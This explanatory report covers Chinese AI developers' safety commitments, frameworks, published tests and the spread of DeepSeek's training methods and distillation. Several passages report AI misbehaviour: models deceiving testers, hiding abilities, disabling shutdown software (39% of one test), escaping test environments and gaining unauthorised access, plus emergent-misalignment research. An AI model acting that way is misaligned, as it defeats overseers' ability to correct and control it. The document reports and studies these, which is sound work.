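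Safety also means different things to different testers. DeepSeek's filter applies rules against hate, violence and crime, but it also requires answers to comply with local policies and forbids explaining how to get around network restrictions. CAISI counted it as a failing that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. A change that raises a Chinese model's score on one of these tests could therefore lower its score on the other.

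Results can also vary by language. According to NIST, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek ran its safety questions in 50 languages, and R1 without the filter scored from 67% in Vietnamese to 84% in Urdu. It averaged 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that refused every question would have scored 80%, higher than both R1 and GPT-4o.

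## Commitments and published practice: whether safety work spread to China and elsewhere

A developer can improve its safety practice in ways that tests of its models wouldn't detect, for example by adopting rules about when to delay a release. Public evidence of such changes falls into four levels, ranked from least to most demanding for the developer. Until the second half of 2026, China's main developers rarely went beyond promises.

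| What the developer does | Examples from outside the United States |
|---|---|
| Signs a promise | Six Asian, Gulf and European companies at Seoul (May 2024); 17 Chinese companies (December 2024); Mistral and the EU's code of practice (2025) |
| Publishes a safety framework | Naver (2024); G42 (2025); Shanghai AI Laboratory with Concordia AI (2025) |
| Reports tests for dangerous capabilities | Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025 and 2026); Tencent, for its Hy4 model (2026) |
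| Delays or withholds a model or its weights | Z.ai, which released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages; Tencent, which held back the weights of Hy4 (both 2026) |

### Promises

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul run by the UK and South Korea. The UK government listed six signers from outside North America: Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. The companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and to plan what they would do if a model reached one of those limits. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

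The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at the summit. On 24 December 2024, two days before DeepSeek released V3, 17 Chinese companies endorsed their own version, a set of AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The AI Industry Alliance organised the effort. It is a trade body with close ties to the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the companies promised to fund safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, accept more outside oversight, and study the safety of frontier systems.

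Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul commitments and found similar and sometimes identical wording. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models, but it lacks the red lines that are central to the Seoul text. A Chinese signer therefore promised to look for severe dangers without saying which ones would make it stop. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to appear welcoming to AI after its crackdown on technology companies a few years earlier.

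Neither set of promises is enforceable, but a ministry backs the Chinese one. The alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a voluntary pledge in China can later become law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary. It helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies to them whether or not they sign. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Mistral, OpenAI and Google, while Meta refused, saying the code restricts innovation. The European Commission also lists Anthropic as a signatory, and says that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. None of the main Chinese, Gulf or Korean developers is on the list. Their absence is weak evidence about their safety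 work, since a company with little business in Europe gains little by signing.

### Frameworks

Naver published a safety framework in June 2024 and G42 published one in February 2025, so at least two of the Seoul signers far from the frontier kept that promise. Among the stronger followers, however, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). By then, Z.ai and Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline by more than a year.

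Signing safety commitments can mean little. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, but the institute's reviewers found that its leaders played down the risks of frontier AI and had set out no strategy for controlling it.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, joined Concordia AI in publishing the closest Chinese counterpart to an American lab's framework. It analyses each danger by where people use the model, where the threat comes from, and which of the model's capabilities would make the harm possible. Chinese companies can adopt the framework but don't have to.

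The government also has a framework, but it is a guide to risks across all of AI rather than a set of rules for one company's releases. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator and has updated it every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without issuing new binding laws.

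The 2025 version warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. It also acknowledged that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it proposed little more in response than a more careful assessment of how security flaws pass from open models into systems built on them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes into much more detail about loss of control. It lists models that acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. It also describes incidents reported by the industry, including models that disabled their shutdown script and models that broke out of a test and entered real systems to get a better score. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself and that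 people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

The same document calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. It describes drawbacks of both open and closed models: users can remove the safeguards from open models, and developers can't fix every copy, but closed models are hard for outsiders to audit.

Loss of control was already in the 2024 version, according to Concordia AI's account of what Chinese experts wrote about that document, although Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) describes it as an addition to the 2026 version. Between the two versions, it went from a general concern to specific behaviours that a tester could look for.

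### Published tests

Concordia AI studied 13 leading Chinese developers between May 2024 and June 2025. Nine had published technical reports, but only three had published specific safety results, and none had reported testing for loss of control or for help with chemical or biological weapons, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025).

A larger count a year later was no more encouraging. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports the results:

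| Safety results for the named model | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| Published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. An average of 95 releases per company must include many small models and minor variants, for which few developers anywhere would publish a separate safety report. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. It is harder to dismiss its other finding, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

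Companies may test their models without publishing the results. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, looked for incidents in Chinese labs' technical papers and found agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems, but none that escaped from a properly secured test environment. The papers don't show whether no such escapes happened or the labs didn't report them. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai started a public ledger of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, then removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

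Testing by other organizations has grown faster than disclosure by the companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that applies the Shanghai framework, includes experiments on whether models can replicate themselves. In July 2025, CAICT published safety test results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk. It has since extended its tests to frontier risks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). But most of CAICT's results are anonymous (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so customers can't use them to choose a safer model and careless developers face no public embarrassment.

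In October 2026, a Beijing group called Fangcun AI named the model it tested, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Named results give DeepSeek a reason to improve that anonymous ones don't. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through the public service, with no money or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions but disabled shutdown software in 39% of the tests in which it was warned of imminent shutdown.

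Tencent published an 81-page system card for Hy4, a model it had launched on 4 November. According to Thorbecke, it was the first system card from a major Chinese company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Tencent's own testers found no sign that Hy4 made break-ins easier than other models did, or that it could give meaningful help with harmful biological experiments.

### Delayed weights and limited skills

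Sunil and Baptista reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking* that Tencent had filtered Hy4's training data, removing material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems but keeping material on finding and fixing flaws. Tencent launched the model first and planned to publish the weights later with the safety report.

This order makes sense for an open-weight developer, which can correct or withdraw a model only before releasing its weights. Filtering the training data should also protect the model for longer than teaching it to refuse, because removing the refusals does not restore knowledge the model never learned. A determined attacker could still train the model on the missing material.

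Other companies took similar steps in the second half of 2026. Z.ai carried out security reviews and released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. ByteDance set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI.

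Some of these steps also make money. While a company holds back its weights, it can't lose customers to rival hosts the way Z.ai did in August 2026. Alibaba can charge for a closed model that nobody else can host. Moonshot's decision is better evidence of caution, because a model with weaker cyber skills is less useful to the security firms that might pay for it.

None of these measures is as strict as Anthropic's decision in April to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Tencent delayed releasing the weights of Hy4, but customers could use the model on launch day.

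### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, has compared companies' safety practices since 2024. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff used public documents, test results and a survey to gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

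The table combines overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer 2026 edition.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
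| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

The average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind was 1.7 points above the average for Z.ai and DeepSeek in summer 2025. The gap was 1.3 points that winter and 1.6 in summer 2026. On this measure, the two Chinese companies barely narrowed the gap in safety practice over the year. However, the last edition used evidence from before 3 June 2026, so it did not cover Tencent's system card or the staged release of GLM-5.3. It also did not grade Tencent or Moonshot.

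Small changes in the scores mean little, because the experts choose how to weight the indicators and not every expert grades every area. DeepSeek's score more than doubled in one edition and more than halved in the next, though its safety work is unlikely to have changed that much.

A more basic objection is that the index rewards companies for publishing the kind of documents American labs publish, mostly in English. The institute conceded part of this in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), noting that self-governance and information sharing are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary schemes: the Seoul commitments, the EU code, reporting to the G7, a statement against building superintelligence, and the institute's own survey. A Chinese company could test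 its models thoroughly, report everything to its regulator and still score badly on most of these five indicators.

The grades for current harms support this objection, since they depend more on how models perform in tests. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, ahead of Meta's D− and xAI's F. In risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review, Z.ai and Alibaba both got an F.

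But language and culture can't explain everything, since Mistral, a European company that publishes in English, came last. The institute now gives its experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each area, and the panel includes Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected the rules they operate under rather than their own safety leadership. They described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

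### How the ideas reached China

The documents show that American and British ideas about safety reached Chinese institutions by several routes, most of which began before Chinese models were close to the frontier.

The earliest channel was scientific contact. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023, prominent Chinese researchers signed a public statement that AI could cause human extinction and attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Singer and colleagues argue that these steps made the topic respectable in Chinese policy circles, though still less important than economic growth. Joint work has continued since, and the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI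 alongside researchers from British and American organisations.

Summits also led to a new institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). A group of well-connected Chinese experts created it after Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes, and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, and none is a commercial developer.

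Like the foreign institutes, CnAISDA represents its country in international discussions. It also advises the government, but Singer and colleagues found no sign that it was set up to test frontier models independently, which is the foreign institutes' main job at home. Its leaders say they have government support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, although the exact relationship is unclear. In July 2025, it hosted the first full session on AI safety at China's main AI conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*).

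The clearest written link to American company practice came after the December 2024 promises. CAICT asked the signers to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams, their test datasets and how they evaluated risk, and pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The technical report based on the Shanghai framework also cites work by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR.

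These links are mainly to think tanks, regulators and research institutes. For safety practice to spread to developers, a company would have to apply a borrowed method to a model it released, and CAICT's request doesn't show that any company did. The four big developers without a framework in mid-2026 still had none even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's were available online.

### Competition and other pressures

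Competition at the frontier can't have produced the early promises. Zhipu signed at Seoul when the best Chinese models were about a year behind the frontier, and the 17 companies made their promises before R1 came out. China's progress in AI did help indirectly. The summit's organisers approached Chinese companies because they considered China the second most important country for frontier AI.

Regulation explains more of what Chinese companies do. People at China's main AI conference in July 2026 told the Asia Society that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance, not as a research priority of their own (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Chinese regulators are mostly concerned with political content and information security. A lab that did only what the rules require would therefore work hard on censorship and much less on preventing its models from helping people make biological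 weapons.

Some of the same people argued that American limits on chips make Chinese models less safe, because labs have less computing power to spare for tests. That may be true of large experiments, but the limits don't explain the missing frameworks, which take staff time but hardly any computing power. The argument also helps companies that want the limits lifted.

China's rules have begun to cover more dangerous behaviour. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), three government bodies told developers of AI agents in May 2026 to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper actions, and officials have started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. SemiAnalysis found that the 2026 framework still imposes no mandatory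 requirements based on a model's capabilities.

American models and Kimi K3 escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, and this probably mattered as well. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over this kind of escape. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended. Moonshot's limits on cyber skills and Tencent's Hy4 followed that autumn. The order of events fits a response to accidents and regulators at least as well as a response to foreign competitors, and there is little sign that customers asked for these measures.

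Competition clearly had an effect in the case of Anthropic's Mythos, though mainly on capabilities. After Anthropic announced the model, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match the model's ability to find security flaws, and in August Z.ai said it had done so, according to Mint (2026). Z.ai then released GLM-5.3's weights in stages and may have been copying some of Anthropic's caution, but the wish to catch up came first.

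Many of the people building Chinese models don't share the fears behind the American frameworks. Some engineers at leading labs told Mint that catastrophe was a distant concern because their models were still months behind and the technology was immature. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thought researchers at American labs might be seeing more dangerous things. A state-affiliated think tank similarly ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

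If these engineers are right about the reason, their caution should grow as their models improve, with a delay about as long as the capability gap. The changes of late 2026 fit this pattern, but so does Z.ai's other plan. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself and also invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how models make decisions. Tang has since said that self-improving AI will need international cooperation to be safe.

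Thorbecke suggests that the Communist Party has a motive for safety work that doesn't depend on competition or on believing that AI could cause extinction, because the party has little reason to tolerate machines that nobody controls. Officials can hold that view and still dismiss foreign warnings. In September 2026, the foreign ministry called American proposals to slow down "fearmongering" on the same day that TC260 published its list of ways AI could escape control.

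## Tracing methods: how cheaper training and open weights spread and what they were used for

Methods are easier to trace than motives because developers who publish their work usually credit the techniques they borrow. American and European developers used DeepSeek's methods for cheaper training in their own models within months of R1's release, and American companies now build products on open-weight Chinese models. Safety researchers use those models too, but there is much less evidence that safety techniques have spread in the same way.

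### Using part of a model at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture of experts, with most of its parameters in separate blocks called experts. In most layers, a router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one that every token uses. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or about one in 18, for each token.

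A router can come to favour a few experts, which leaves others poorly trained and some chips idle. Earlier designs penalised uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts receive a token but not how much their output counts.

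The mixture of experts predates DeepSeek. DeepSeek's report builds on GShard, a 2021 design from Google, and *Assembly of Experts* (2025) notes that Mistral released a model of this kind, Mixtral, in late 2023. Mixtral used 28% of its parameters for each token (13 billion of 46.7 billion), while DeepSeek's V3 used 5.5%. DeepSeek took an American and European idea much further and published the details.

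Willison points out in *DeepSeek v3* that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) as training V3, on about the same amount of text. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two ratios match partly by chance, because the companies used different chips and arithmetic, but the match suggests that V3's sparse design accounts for much of the saving.

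### Less precise arithmetic

Developers usually store most of the numbers in training with 16 bits each. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy calculation with 8 bits, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. The drawback is coarser rounding, because an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values. If one number in a large table is far bigger than the rest, scaling the table to fit it can round many of the others to almost zero.

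DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also added up intermediate results at higher precision and kept 16 or 32 bits for the most sensitive parts of the model. In trials on two smaller models, these methods changed the training error by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit arithmetic. Other researchers had worked on low-precision training for years, but DeepSeek says it was the first to show that 8-bit training worked on an extremely large model.

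### Scoring answers against each other

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes a later stage of training cheaper. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to answer questions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. A reward for a right answer to an easy question teaches the model little, so the standard method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with the prediction. That second model is usually about as large as the first.

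DeepSeek's researchers removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024), almost a year before R1. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group replaces the prediction. Each answer's score, called its advantage, is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

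| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes every token of the first answer, the right one, more likely and every token of the other three less likely. The push on the right answer is three times as strong as the push on each wrong one. A cap on the effect of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the model from changing too fast.

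If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have scored only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO reduces the number of full-size models in memory from three to two. But the developer usually has to generate more answers per question. For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each training step. It checked maths answers against the known result and ran programs against tests, so it didn't need another model to judge them. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this training raised the model's score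 on an American maths competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, so the whole dataset took 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek assumed that renting a chip costs $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
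| V3: training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Extra cost of R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) found that DeepSeek's reported cost for training V3 was, if anything, rather high for a model of this design, although some people suspected the company of hiding the true cost. Given the size of the model and the dataset, the reported cost implies that the chips ran at only about 23% of their theoretical speed. This estimate relies on DeepSeek's own count of tokens, which outsiders can't verify.

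The $5.6 million figure is believable as the cost of one successful training run, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model. According to DeepSeek's report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of serving customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, a $5.6 million run would imply total research computing costs of roughly $25 million to $58 million.

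SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* gives much larger figures, about $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers and $944 million to operate them. These aren't the cost of V3 either, because the servers last for years and DeepSeek shares them with its parent hedge fund. The smallest of all these figures is the most relevant for a rival repeating a known training method, while the larger ones are more relevant for a rival that has to discover its own.

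The $294,000 figure for training R1 has similar limits. It excludes experiments on a smaller model and, above all, the cost of training V3, which makes up 95% of the two models' combined total of $5.87 million.

### Who adopted the methods

Researchers began to reproduce R1's training within days. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a small Qwen model on a number puzzle for less than $30 and released the work as TinyZero. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, as R1-Zero had. The puzzle was far easier than the problems R1 can solve, so TinyZero showed that the training method worked on a simple task, but not that anyone could build R1 for $30.

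Larger developers also adopted GRPO. Meta used it to train SWE-RL, a software-repair model that appeared in February 2025 and is described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models on answers written by R1, then used GRPO on the largest, and credited DeepSeek for both in its report that May. In June, Mistral reported training its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified form of GRPO. TNG, a German consultancy, instead used DeepSeek's weights, merging parts of V3 and R1 into a new model, Chimera.

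GRPO has since become routine. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses it to study how a question's difficulty affects what a model learns, and credits DeepSeek with introducing it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

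This record covers only developers that publish their training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much they took from DeepSeek. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds its own efficiency gains, and that American labs would match V3's savings without copying it. OpenAI's o1, released before R1, shows that at least one lab already had its own working method for training reasoning models.

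### Businesses that use Chinese weights

The fullest account of American companies using Chinese models is a report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published in November 2026. The two chairmen, both Republicans, are not neutral, since they want to reduce American dependence on Chinese AI. Their foreword compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. When the inquiry opened in April, one of them, John Moolenaar, had already said that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

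The report's case studies are more reliable than its warnings because they are based on what the companies told the committees. A company under investigation for using Chinese models has little reason to exaggerate how much it uses them.

- **Airbnb** used Alibaba's Qwen in a customer service agent that it launched in 2025.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and released it in March 2026. It disclosed the connection only afterwards.
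- **DoorDash** approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when a company pays to use them over the internet. None of the three listed safety as a reason, so these customers gave Chinese developers little incentive to improve it. DoorDash did add its own protections, treating the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

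Nobody knows how common such use is. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees argue that this could greatly understate the total, because a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't appear in the data. But OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around for low prices, which would make the figure too high.

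Uren found the report vague about specific risks because its warning, that ordinary security tests might miss problems, applies to any AI model. He thought the more serious danger was that American labs would lose customers to models that were good enough and far cheaper.

Political pressure may reverse some of this adoption. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, also has its own competing models, Grok, to promote.

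The committees want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to support American open-weight models with public computing power. They also recommend giving the developers of those models "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This would be an authorised form of distillation, which the same report condemns Chinese developers for using.

### Distillation from American models

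DeepSeek openly applied distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to its own work, using 800,000 examples to turn six smaller Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful for this. Epoch AI took R1's success as a sign that a limited number of such answers can turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing the same to their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, so the better-known DeepSeek and Moonshot together accounted for less than a fifth. OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month, though the Google example described by Lawfare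 involved only 100,000 queries. The White House repeated the accusation in an April memo.

The most detailed official account is the notice that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) summarises the charges:

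- Since at least late 2024, the companies had extracted capabilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.
- They bought access through a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around limits on Chinese users.
- They used special prompts to reveal reasoning that the American companies hide.
- The Chinese government was probably aware of this.

The agencies concluded that distillation was "the critical core" of the companies' work, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026).

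China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the charges had no factual or legal basis. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use and accuses Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

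The ministry is right that American companies also distil Chinese models, as Nvidia's use of R1 shows. But DeepSeek's licence allows anyone to distil R1, while the American labs forbid competitors to train on their outputs. The dispute is therefore about the use of false accounts and whether the American labs' terms are fair, which the ministry also contests.

The Chinese companies' gains are harder to estimate. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models, so the volume was large enough to matter. The agencies inferred from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation was central, but neither measures how much the models improved. Denain and Wu looked for indirect evidence, reasoning that a company that learns from the frontier should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its computing on final training runs. MiniMax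 fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so they called the evidence inconclusive.

DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web pages that include AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, couldn't be certain, but said other groups' replications suggested that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without such examples. This supports DeepSeek's account of R1 but doesn't resolve the later accusations about Claude.

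Distillation could make the leading labs race harder, because it shortens the time they can profit from an advance. It is also making them more secretive. The agencies advised them to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Hiding their models' reasoning and altering answers would also make it harder for outside researchers to study the models' safety.

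### Larger runs or wider access

Amodei's prediction that labs would put the savings into better models depends on how much a more capable model is worth. In his example, a method that doubles efficiency lets a company spend $5 million to build a model that used to cost $10 million. But if a better model is worth much more, the company will still spend $10 million, or raise more money, to build a more capable one. He thought American and Chinese labs would soon use any of DeepSeek's innovations they hadn't already found in training runs costing billions. The growth in spending after R1 fits this prediction, but no public document links a particular large run to money saved by one of DeepSeek's methods.

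There is also good evidence that small groups gained access. A university team could reproduce the basic result for $30, and R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025. Anysphere could build a model that it said was comparable to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic without paying to pre-train one. But all of these groups depended on a base model that a richer company had paid for and chosen to give away. GRPO reduced only the last 5% of R1's cost and did not help a small laboratory afford the rest.

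The two effects can occur together, and Amodei predicted both in his interview with ChinaTalk. He expected many developers to produce models as good as V3 cheaply, and several to spend much more on stronger ones. Larger training runs advance the frontier, so they matter for how fast the leading labs are moving. Wider access increases the number of developers whose safety practice matters, because anyone who retrains an open model can weaken its safeguards, deliberately or not.

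### Safety research on Chinese models

Open weights also gave safety researchers access to models. Many of their experiments involve retraining a model or examining its internal activity, which outsiders can do freely only with open weights. Alibaba's Qwen has become a standard choice, partly because some versions are small enough for a university to run.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then began to give malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters. Researchers need much less computing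 power to investigate the cause in models this small.

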